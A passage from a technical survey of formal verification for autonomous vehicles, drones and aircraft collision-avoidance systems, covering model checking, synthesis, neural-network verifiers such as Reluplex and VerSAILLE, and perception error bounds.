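The third system, the cruise control, shows how a proof about decisions can connect to a proof about motion. Other researchers had already used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a car avoids collisions if it follows certain rules. One of these rules is that the car may accelerate only when a formula for the safe distance holds. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and changes lanes only if it believes the lane change is safe. These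 results hold for every combination of inputs, including when the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time.

Two gaps remain between the proofs. First, the belief "safe" has to be true whenever the agent holds it, which depends on the sensors and on the program that evaluates the formula. Second, the motion proof requires a moving car to brake once the distance is no longer safe. The agent has a rule for braking, but the property Dennis and colleagues report covers only acceleration.

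### The car that indicated right and moved left

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) examines the Lateral State Manager, part of the self-driving software that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing. The Lateral State Manager keeps track of the stages of a lane change. It receives one of three requests (no change, left or right) from a strategic planner and sends commands to a path planner. An earlier study had found that the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore required that the car always change lanes to the side it has indicated.

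They checked the requirement in three ways. For the tool Supremica, they translated the company's MATLAB code by hand into a state machine with 20 variables. They expressed the requirement as a second state machine that gets stuck as soon as a lane change ends on the wrong side. The two machines together had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica took less than a second to find that they could get stuck, and it produced a sequence of 43 events that led to a stuck state.

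The second translation was into TLA+, a language that Lamport designed for specifying systems, and took 250 lines. The TLA+ model checker found the same violation in a trace of five steps. The two trace lengths are not comparable, because one step in TLA+ can cover a whole function of the original program.

For the third check, Selvaraj and colleagues rewrote the software in SPARK, a programming language whose tools prove statements about the code. Programmers attach conditions to each procedure that state what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A single condition for the whole module was not enough, so they added more to the individual procedures. The tools proved most of these but not the decisive one, and gave too little information to show whether the code was wrong or the conditions were too weak. SPARK is still useful for checking for other errors, such as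 division by zero, which would be awkward to model in the other two tools.

*Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) reports that code reviews and simulation confirmed the violation was a real bug. This is stronger evidence that model checking helps in industry than the satellite case is, because the program was a product a company was developing. But the study covers only one requirement of one module. The researchers also knew of a closely related fault beforehand, so the study doesn't show how many unsuspected errors the tools would have found.

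Translation by hand was the weak point, because the translator can introduce errors and Selvaraj doubts that the method would work for larger programs. He and others later tried to derive a model automatically by feeding inputs to the software and observing its reactions. One algorithm failed to learn a model, and another succeeded after they simplified the inputs. However, the simplifications made the indicator requirement difficult to express, and nobody formally verified the learned model.

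### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A modelling error can also make a faulty program look safe. Selvaraj describes two such errors in proofs with differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X. In one, the surroundings adapt to the controller, so a car that never brakes appears safe because the model always moves the obstacle out of its way. This happens when the engineer's assumptions exclude every run that ends in a collision, whatever the car does.

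In the other error, the assumptions remove every situation in which the controller has to act. The drone's original rules would pass if the model included the assumption that people are never below when the battery is low. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run remains and every property holds trivially. Selvaraj and his co-authors proved conditions that rule out both errors. A simple partial test is to have the tool search for a run in which the battery is low and people are below, because the proof about landing is worthless if the tool cannot produce one.

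### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

A BDI agent selects from plans that its programmers wrote. A planner, like the one in the Remote Agent, instead composes new sequences of actions, using descriptions of when each action is possible and what it changes. There are far too many possible sequences to check one by one.

Engineers can check the planning model, which consists of the action descriptions and the rules for combining them. If a model checker shows that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a dangerous state, the result covers every plan that follows the model's rules. It doesn't cover errors in the planner's code that let it break those rules. The search can also become too large, because the model has to allow for every goal and every starting situation.

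The alternative is to check each plan before the machine carries it out. This takes far less work, since a small program can follow one plan step by step. Suppose the drone starts with 45% of its battery and must be back with at least 10%:

| Step | Use | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| fly to A | 12% | 33% |
| take photographs | 3% | 30% |
| fly to B | 9% | 21% |
| return from B | 14% | 7% |

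The drone has enough charge for each individual action, but the whole plan breaks the requirement, and the checker rejects it after four subtractions. A check just before each step would come too late, because every way home from B uses part of the reserve.

Real actions can fail, so the checker may have to follow many branches of one plan. It also has to finish before the situation changes, and the machine needs something safe to do if the checker keeps rejecting plans. Both methods rely on the same action descriptions. If the 14% for the return flight assumes still air, neither will detect that the drone can't get home in a headwind.

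### Computing the strategy

Engineers can synthesize the decision program instead of writing it and then checking it. They specify the requirements and what the surroundings may do, and a tool computes a strategy that meets the requirements in every permitted case. The resulting program is correct by construction, relative to that specification.

For safety requirements, the computation works backwards, like the Hamilton-Jacobi methods but with discrete states. It starts with the states that break a requirement. It then adds every state from which the surroundings can force the system into one of these, whatever the program chooses, and repeats this until there are no more to add. In the example, being at B with 21% is one of the states found, so the strategy forbids flying to B when the drone is at A with 30%. If returning from A uses 12%, the drone can turn back there and arrive with 18%.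 Supervisory control theory, on which Supremica is based, produces a strategy of this kind, called a supervisor, which blocks only the forbidden steps. The supervisor also ensures that the system can still complete its task, so it cannot simply keep the drone on the ground.

Synthesis from temporal logic can handle richer requirements, such as "visit every area again and again, and whenever you find a person, report it". *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists applications that include a driverless car in a city and search-and-rescue missions. The tool can also report that no strategy exists, which is useful to know before anyone writes the program. For example, no strategy can guarantee that the drone lands before its battery runs out, but never on people, if people may appear under it at any moment.

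Computing time limits which specifications engineers can use. For general linear temporal logic, the usual form, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. For a length of 10, 2 to the power 2¹⁰ already has 309 digits. The search-and-rescue work used a restricted form called General Reactivity (1), for which the time grows at most with about the cube of the number of states. This is a great improvement, but 20 yes/no facts already give about a million states, whose cube is about 10¹⁸.

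The restricted form also lets a strategy satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false, because each specification reads "if the surroundings keep these assumptions, the system meets these requirements". If one assumption is that people eventually leave the landing site, the drone can satisfy the specification without ever landing, by hovering across the only exit to keep them there. This resembles Selvaraj's first modelling error, but here the computer may produce such a strategy even if nobody made a mistake in the program.

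Synthesis remains less common than checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appeared in 130, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15, though Azaiez and colleagues see synthesis becoming more common.

### How far explicit rules reach

Explicit decision rules are arguably the easiest layer to verify. They have discrete states, so engineers avoid the undecidable problems of hybrid systems, and a failed check usually produces a sequence of events that a programmer can follow. Supremica searched 1.5 million states in under a second, so current tools can probably check a module of this size easily. Dennis and colleagues add that explicit beliefs and goals let the machine report why it made a choice, which is valuable after an accident.

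Checking these programs is easy partly because the hard questions lie outside them. The cruise control's rules are short because the single belief "safe" stands for the whole motion proof and everything the sensors have to get right. Similarly, Zenuity's module managed only the stages of a lane change. Another program, which Selvaraj and colleagues did not check, decided whether to change lanes.

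The opposing view is that rules written by people cannot cover everything a useful autonomous system has to handle. A household robot that has to tidy any kitchen would need beliefs about objects its programmers have never seen. It would also need far more beliefs than the satellite agent, which was already difficult to check. Explicit rules can also omit something important, as Uber's list of goals for pedestrians did in Tempe.

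Explicit rules are worth keeping for a machine with a limited task, such as a satellite or a lane-change module, because engineers can check them thoroughly. For open-ended tasks, rules will probably be used mainly to limit what another kind of planner may do.

### Planners built on language models

A language model can serve as such a planner. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and a description of the scene, and writes a list of steps chosen from a menu of skills, such as "fly to the park" or "release the parcel". It has no guards that an engineer could inspect, and nobody can test it on every instruction it might receive.

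The finished list can go through the same check as any other plan, because the checker doesn't depend on where the plan came from. Suppose someone asks the drone to bring a parcel to the people waving in the park, and the language model writes "fly to the park, land, release the parcel". If the scene description includes the people, the checker rejects the landing. The model can then try again with the reason for the rejection added to its instructions, but it isn't guaranteed to find an acceptable plan in time.

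This check covers the order of the steps and their stated effects. It doesn't establish that the scene description is true or that the skill "land" works as described. The rule may also be wrong, particularly if a language model translated it from ordinary language into logic. If "do not endanger anyone" becomes "do not land on anyone", the checker will approve a plan that drops the parcel from 20 metres above the crowd, because that plan satisfies the translated rule.

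A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands, leaves even less to check. It has no list of named steps and no entry in its memory that an engineer can read as "people below", so engineers cannot identify the beliefs they would need to check a property such as "never does what it believes to be unsafe". They can only check the movements themselves or analyse the network together with the machine it moves.

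Formal work on learned components is still a small part of the field. Of the 181 papers Azaiez and colleagues examined, 31 applied formal methods to robots with at least one such component. The yearly number has risen since 2018 but was at most six in 2024, the last year they counted.

A vision-language-action model can also be trained to write out its planned steps before it acts. Checking that text takes little effort and may catch a bad plan early. But the network outputs its movement commands separately, so checking the text does not guarantee that the commands will match it.

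## Controllers produced by optimisation or learning

Some controllers contain no rules such as "land if the battery is low", which engineers could read and check for cases where they go wrong. Their decisions come from numbers, either scores that an optimiser puts in a large table or neural network weights set by training. ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid mid-air collisions, exists in both forms, although the published neural networks are prototypes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing it to replace TCAS, the older system that large passenger aircraft have to carry.

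### A table of scores

The version of ACAS X for airliners gives the pilot only vertical advice. It has 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a "clear of conflict" message that requires no action. The developers used a computer to work out when to issue each one, instead of writing the rules by hand. They described encounters as a Markov decision process, with probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. A near collision loses many points, and an advisory loses a few because needless alarms disturb pilots. For every situation on a grid, the computer then calculated the expected score of each advisory over all possible futures. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the best score.

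The optimisation keeps the average risk low, but the table can still give bad advice in a particular situation. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the system's developers to look for such situations in a version called run 13. The dangerous state is a near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft is within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically.

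No system can rule this state out, because no advisory will help two aircraft that are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out when each advisory is safe by proving results about the aircraft's motion, without using the table. They then compared the table with those results.

### Where an advisory is safe

The model contains two aircraft, the ownship, which carries ACAS X, and an intruder. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the ownship changes only its vertical speed. The model assumes perfect sensors. It also assumes that the pilot reacts to an advisory within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at no less than g/4 (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) until the ownship reaches the advised rate. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the pilot reacts within 3 seconds and accelerates at no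 less than g/3.

Suppose the advisory is to climb and the pilot reacts at once. Let v be the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder, u the advised rate in the same terms, and a = g/4. A pilot who does the bare minimum follows a parabola and then a straight line:

height(t) = v·t + ½·a·t² until t = (u − v)/a, and u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards

A pilot who climbs harder will be above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every future moment, the intruder is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the path. The intruder positions that meet this condition form the advisory's safe region.

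For example, an ownship in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). An intruder, also in level flight, is 10,000 ft ahead, and the gap closes at 500 ft/s. The two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally from second 19 to second 21. The ownship has climbed at least 436 ft by second 19, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 336 ft above the ownship's original altitude.

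The pilot's delay changes this result because the model allows the ownship to accelerate at up to g/3 in the wrong direction before the pilot reacts. After five seconds of that, the ownship could still be 168 ft below its original altitude at second 19, even though it is climbing by then. The same advisory is now safe only if the intruder is more than 268 ft below the ownship's original altitude.

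Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that no near collision occurs if the intruder starts in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it. The safe region is the invariant, as "the vehicle can still stop" was for the braking vehicle. The proof treats the delay and accelerations as symbols, so it remains valid when the developers change these values or replace the table.

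The condition "at every future moment" is awkward to evaluate billions of times, so Jeannin and colleagues derived a few ordinary inequalities for the region's boundary and proved that they describe the same region as the original condition. Checking a table entry then took only simple arithmetic.

### Comparing the table with the proof

Run 13 stores its scores in two sub-tables with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, which ACAS X interpolates one after the other. The comparison had to cover their combinations. The horizontal situation, described by the angle and speed of approach and the distance, has 187 × 37 × 101 = 698,819 combinations. The vertical situation and the state of the current advisory have 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 928,125. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 698,819 × 928,125 = 648,591,384,375 grid points.

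With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3% of the total, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe although another one was. The remaining 97.7% includes both safe points and points where no advisory could be proved safe, and the published results don't separate the two groups. With an immediate reaction, counterexamples made up 2.4% of the points.

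In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship climbs at the same rate. They approach each other horizontally at 180 ft/s. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and the pilot obeys immediately. The equations of motion give these positions:

| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's position if the ownship keeps climbing | Intruder's position if the pilot obeys |
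|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 ft above | 1,200 ft above |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | same altitude | 445 ft above |
| 19.5 s | 490 ft | 750 ft below | 70 ft above |
| 22.2 s | 4 ft | 1,020 ft below | 65 ft below |

Without the advisory, the aircraft would have crossed in altitude while they were still far apart, but levelling off delayed the crossing until they met. Jeannin and colleagues traced the bad advice mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. This is perhaps the best argument for the method, because it led to a repair while the design could still change.

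Many of the 15.2 billion counterexamples may be false alarms, because the model requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also proves safe regions for advisories that can still be corrected by a later advisory. This is a fairer test of a mild advisory such as "do not climb", which may be enough for now and need strengthening later.

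The comparison can also miss dangers because it covers only the grid points. Interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a grid cell even if it is not the best at any corner. The comparison also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes during flight, for example near the ground or when the other aircraft carries the system too.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The most restrictive assumption in these proofs is that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced it with a game between two players. The intruder can choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit c and change it any number of times, and the ownship has to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does. A confused pilot may happen to make the worst possible move, even though real intruders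 don't try to collide.

If the intruder can accelerate at up to c, the ownship can compensate by accelerating at g/4 + c instead of g/4. Even if the intruder accelerates at c in the same direction, the difference between their accelerations is still at least g/4. Relative to the intruder, the encounter is then no worse than before, so the old safe region remains valid. If the ownship can accelerate at up to g/2, which Jeannin and colleagues give as the usual limit, the proof covers intruders that accelerate at up to g/4.

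This result is weaker than the earlier proof, which covered every pilot who obeys the advisory. It shows only that a pilot can escape by choosing the right acceleration, which is higher than the advisory requires. Under this strategy, the ownship keeps accelerating at c after it reaches the target rate, in case the intruder does the same. If the intruder flies straight instead, the ownship still gains more than 9,600 ft/min of vertical speed in 20 seconds at g/4, far beyond normal flight. The model permits this because it limits acceleration but not speed, so the strategy is more useful as evidence that an escape exists than as a manoeuvre for a pilot to fly.

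### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, issues one of five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its table of scores needed more than 2 GB of memory, which worried the developers because certified aircraft computers have little. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and outputs a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

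A network accepts any real numbers as inputs, so nobody can check its outputs one by one, as they could the finite entries of a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum x of values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of this function has two straight pieces, one for positive x and one for negative x.

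If every unit is restricted to one of its linear pieces, the whole network becomes a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly find an input that violates a property or show that none exists. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each with two linear pieces, so a complete search would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

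Bound propagation avoids many of these splits. It starts with the permitted range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, how small or large each value can become. If a unit's sum is always positive or always negative, only one linear piece of its function applies, so it needs no split. For example, a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y equal to their sum. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.

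| Case | First unit | Second unit | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| x ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Without a split, the bounds allow y to reach 2, which is a false alarm. The two units can never both be 1, but the separate ranges don't preserve that relation, just as the boxes for the braking vehicle lost the relation between gap and speed. Splitting on the first unit also settles the second and proves the property in both cases.

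Reluplex combines the two ideas and postpones splitting. It represents the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. The algorithm repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

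They tested ten properties, some on dozens of networks and others on just one. For 42 networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. For one network, they proved that it advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property concerned the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took almost 110 hours of computing in total, and the checks on four others ran out of time.

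One failed property turned out to be a poor requirement. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, but 35 networks violated this. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that was a turn, "clear of conflict" may score badly even when nothing is near. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.

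Rounding errors could also affect the results. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers and monitors the accumulated error. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### A drone that turns into the intruder's path

The properties that Reluplex proved are open-loop, meaning they concern a single set of inputs and the resulting output. A collision depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed conditions favourable to the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows every command exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A system that fails even under these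 conditions needs repair before anyone studies sensor errors.

Bak and Tran put a rounding step in front of the networks, so that nearby positions, speeds and headings produce the same inputs. Each network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so the method can run the networks on the inputs it needs instead of analysing their layers. The rounding errors don't build up in the model of the motion, because only the networks receive rounded values.

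The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all near collisions into small sets of states. At first, Bak and Tran rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For one such set and the command that led to it, compute every state in which the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where the output really is that command.
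4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach this set of collisions. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

Working backwards saves effort because the search skips all the encounters that end safely. The paths it finds are those of the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks.

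They found real collisions within a minute. In one, a drone flies at about 114 ft/s (125 km/h), and an intruder approaches from behind at about 1,100 ft/s (1,207 km/h). The drone is already clear of the intruder's path, and from the published starting values, the two would pass about 4,260 ft apart if the drone flew straight on. The collision avoidance network instead causes a near collision by commanding a weak right turn when the intruder is still 54,540 ft away. It keeps the drone turning right for almost a minute, and the two end up 254 ft apart.

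The encounter is extreme because the intruder is flying at close to the speed of sound. But both speeds are within the range the researchers trained the networks for, so a proof for the whole range has to cover them.

This is consistent with the Reluplex results. A rule about what the network does when an intruder is directly ahead can be true without applying to an intruder from behind. More such rules would help only if someone knew which turns were wrong. A right turn is often reasonable, and whether it's harmful here depends on the drone's speed, the intruder's course and the commands of the following 50 seconds.

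In another case, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the order comes too late. The drone is so slow that the intruder still comes within 309 ft of it. The network would nevertheless satisfy an open-loop property that requires a turn in this situation.

Simulation rarely found such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and an average batch contained about 17 near collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference also changed over time, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. Random simulation of these encounters found no near collisions with the drone flying faster than 343 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

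The method can also prove safety: with the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proof holds for the rounded system, not the original networks, and the model checks for collisions only once per second. Engineers could make the proof apply to the aircraft by installing the rounding step there too. The networks would then behave like a very large table again, but would need little memory.

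### Keeping a network inside a proved envelope

Many closed-loop tools propagate a set of initial states through the network and the aircraft in turn, so their results cover only a fixed period, usually seconds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out that an adaptive cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Their method, VerSAILLE, handles the motion and the network in separate proofs. Engineers first prove in differential dynamic logic that a control envelope is safe, and then prove that the network never chooses an action outside it.

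The braking vehicle, with its braking of 5 m/s² and its decision cycle of 0.1 seconds, shows how the envelope becomes a question about a network. Its invariant was d ≥ v²/10, where d is the gap in metres and v the speed in m/s. Suppose a network N now reads d and v and outputs the acceleration c. For a vehicle that is still moving at the end of the cycle, c is inside the envelope if it lies between −5 and +2 m/s² and

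d ≥ 0.1·v + 0.005·c + (v + 0.1·c)²/10

The tool searches for a pair d, v that satisfies the invariant but for which c = N(d, v) breaks this condition. At 10 m/s and a gap of 11 m, for example, an output of 0.5 m/s² would be a violation because it requires a gap of 11.10 m.

If no violation exists, the induction from the motion proof covers the network for unlimited time, even though the tool checks only single decisions. Unlike the ordinary Reluplex properties, this open-loop property comes from the motion proof and covers every state in the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that this transfer from envelope to network is sound.

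The condition contains squared terms, but the usual neural network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues so developed a second algorithm, Mosaic, which encloses the curved boundaries between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Some of the violations it finds are false alarms caused by this approximation. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each violation, so Mosaic can replace the network there with one linear formula and check the original condition exactly. Mosaic also groups the queries by input region, which reduced up to 39 trillion possible queries to about 19,000 for the collision avoidance networks.

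These networks are a compressed version of the vertical system, with 270 ReLUs each and one network per previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues used the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues as the envelope and considered only intruders in level flight:

| Previous advisory | Result | Computing time | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
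| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network's advisory to the pilot changes from a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more to a descent at the same rate. The near collision occurs six seconds later.

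The two positive results exclude "clear of conflict", and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when they also allowed intruders to climb or descend. Because a change of advisory switches control to a different network, the unlimited guarantee would cover the complete system only if all eight networks passed.

The unsafe results may be more useful. The tool lists all the regions where a network leaves the envelope, so engineers know where to retrain it or where another controller should take over. Similarly, when Teuber and colleagues verified a network that steers an airship in wind, they found that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its operating range, even though it performed very well on average.

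### How large a network the proofs can handle

Published sizes are easy to misread because they refer to different questions. Some verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they examine only a tiny neighbourhood of one input, for example to show that slight noise doesn't change the label of a picture. A controller needs a proof for every state it may encounter. Teuber and colleagues give these figures for 2024:

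| Question | Largest networks |
|---|---|
| does the output stay the same near one given input? | hundreds of thousands of ReLUs |
| does a property hold for all inputs, outside control? | about 100 ReLUs |
| is the controlled machine safe for unlimited time, in earlier work? | about 30 units |
| the same, with VerSAILLE | 270 ReLUs |

Mosaic's worst-case computing time doubles with every additional ReLU, although it is usually much faster in practice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and cites the success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could verify networks in real use. That is reasonable for statements about a network's outputs, but the collisions that Bak and Tran found show that such statements can fall far short of proving an aircraft safe.

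Rounding the inputs avoids the problem of network size, since the method only has to run the network. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of variables. In the ACAS Xu search, two position coordinates, one heading and two speeds define the pieces of the collision set. Halving all the rounding steps multiplies the number of pieces by 32, from 1.3 million to about 40 million, and each additional variable would double that factor.

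Within these limits, the choice of method greatly affects computing time. An earlier study had proved a simplified version of the horizontal system safe for one fixed pair of speeds, using a forward method that took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute. Their computer had 128 virtual processors, so the proof took at most 2.2 processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the earlier time. Both proofs covered only one pair of speeds, and the forward methods applied to the full ACAS Xu networks had covered only particular encounters with small sets of starting states.

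These collision avoidance networks are unusually well suited to proof because they have few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and the danger is easy to state as two distances. Even so, the attempt to prove the drone networks safe over their whole operating range found collisions, and only two of the eight vertical networks passed for level intruders. For a controller of this kind, VerSAILLE is probably the most promising approach if someone has already proved an envelope, because it gives a guarantee without a time limit. If no envelope exists, the backward search is a good way to check quickly whether the controller has a serious fault.

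## Perception errors in the proof

Unlike the collision avoidance networks, a network that reads camera images receives many thousands of numbers, each of which means almost nothing on its own. Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways is a common test case. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. A controller then steers by these estimates. The safety requirements in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) are that the aircraft stays within 8 m of the centre line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it.

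### A property nobody can write down

To check TaxiNet on its own, engineers would need a property such as "if the picture shows the centre line 3 m to the left, the output is 3 m". TaxiNet's pictures have 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, so the "if" part would be a condition on 216,000 numbers. Nobody knows how to write this condition, or one that specifies which pixel values show a pedestrian. If engineers could write it, they would have little need for the network. There are also too many possible pictures to list. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a common format of 224 × 224 pixels allows about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different images.

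The model also lacks the link between the world and the image. An aircraft at the same spot takes different pictures at noon, at dusk and in rain, so its position alone doesn't determine what the network receives. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as one module that takes the true position as input and outputs an estimate of it. This module is easy to specify, because the estimate should be close to the true position. But the module also includes the weather and the light, which no verifier can analyse, so engineers have to replace it with something simpler.

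### Modelling the camera

One replacement is a mathematical model of the camera. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft-landing project in which researchers wrote the geometry of a pinhole camera as a neural network and joined it to the network that steers. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, so existing verifiers can analyse it. In another project, researchers built a road scene out of triangles and divided the vehicle's positions into regions, within each of which the camera records the same image, so the steering network has to process only one image per region. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour.

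These proofs use no statistics, but each one holds only for a particular scene and an ideal lens. A real taxiway has tyre marks, puddles and shadows that are not in the model.

A generative model is more realistic. This neural network learns from example images to produce plausible pictures for a given position. Researchers have used one to verify a taxiing controller, and their proof covers every picture the model can produce. They also measured how well the model covers the range of plausible images, but this measurement is again only a statistic. If the example images included no wet taxiway in low sun, the proof probably doesn't cover that condition.

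### An error bound as a contract

A perception contract limits how far an estimate computed from a camera image may be from the truth, without modelling the image itself. Engineers prove that the rest of the machine is safe for every estimate the contract allows, then use labelled data to check whether the estimates from the camera and network stay within that limit.

For the braking vehicle, the proof required a gap of at least 11.414 m at 10 m/s before the vehicle could choose freely. If the contract allows an error of 1 m in the measured gap, the vehicle must measure at least 12.414 m. A fixed bound is often larger than necessary at short range, because sensors tend to be less accurate at long range. If the error can reach 5 m at a distance of 100 m, a fixed bound of 5 m raises the required measurement to 16.4 m, whereas a contract that allows an error of 5% of the true distance raises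 it to only 12.0 m. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that automatically search for variable bounds that allow the safety proof to succeed and choose the one that best fits the data.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies a fixed bound on perception error to a similar taxiing system. The aircraft starts on the centre line, moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the line for 20 seconds. The analysis assumes that the error can take any value within the bound at every moment, including the most harmful one. Lin and colleagues set the bound by running the network on simulated runway images and measuring its errors. The aircraft stays safe for bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the original controller fails, but they found other controller settings that pass.

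This guarantee covers persistent errors, which are the dangerous ones here. The controller weights the estimated distance by 0.013 per metre and the heading by 0.44 per radian. A constant heading error of 10 degrees therefore has the same effect as a distance error of 5.9 m, so the aircraft settles 5.9 m from the centre line. With a constant error of 17 degrees, it settles at the 10 m limit. Errors of the same size that changed sign from one image to the next would largely cancel out.

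The 99.68% is the share of pictures with errors within the bound, not the probability that a run is safe. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, a 20-second run has 200 pictures, and at a rate of 0.32%, an average of 0.64 of them would have errors outside the bound. One such error won't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer rules that out. A tool for verifying neural networks can't prove that the error always stays within the bound, because the contract compares the network's output with the aircraft's true position, and the network's input doesn't contain that position as a number.

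### Deriving what the network must achieve

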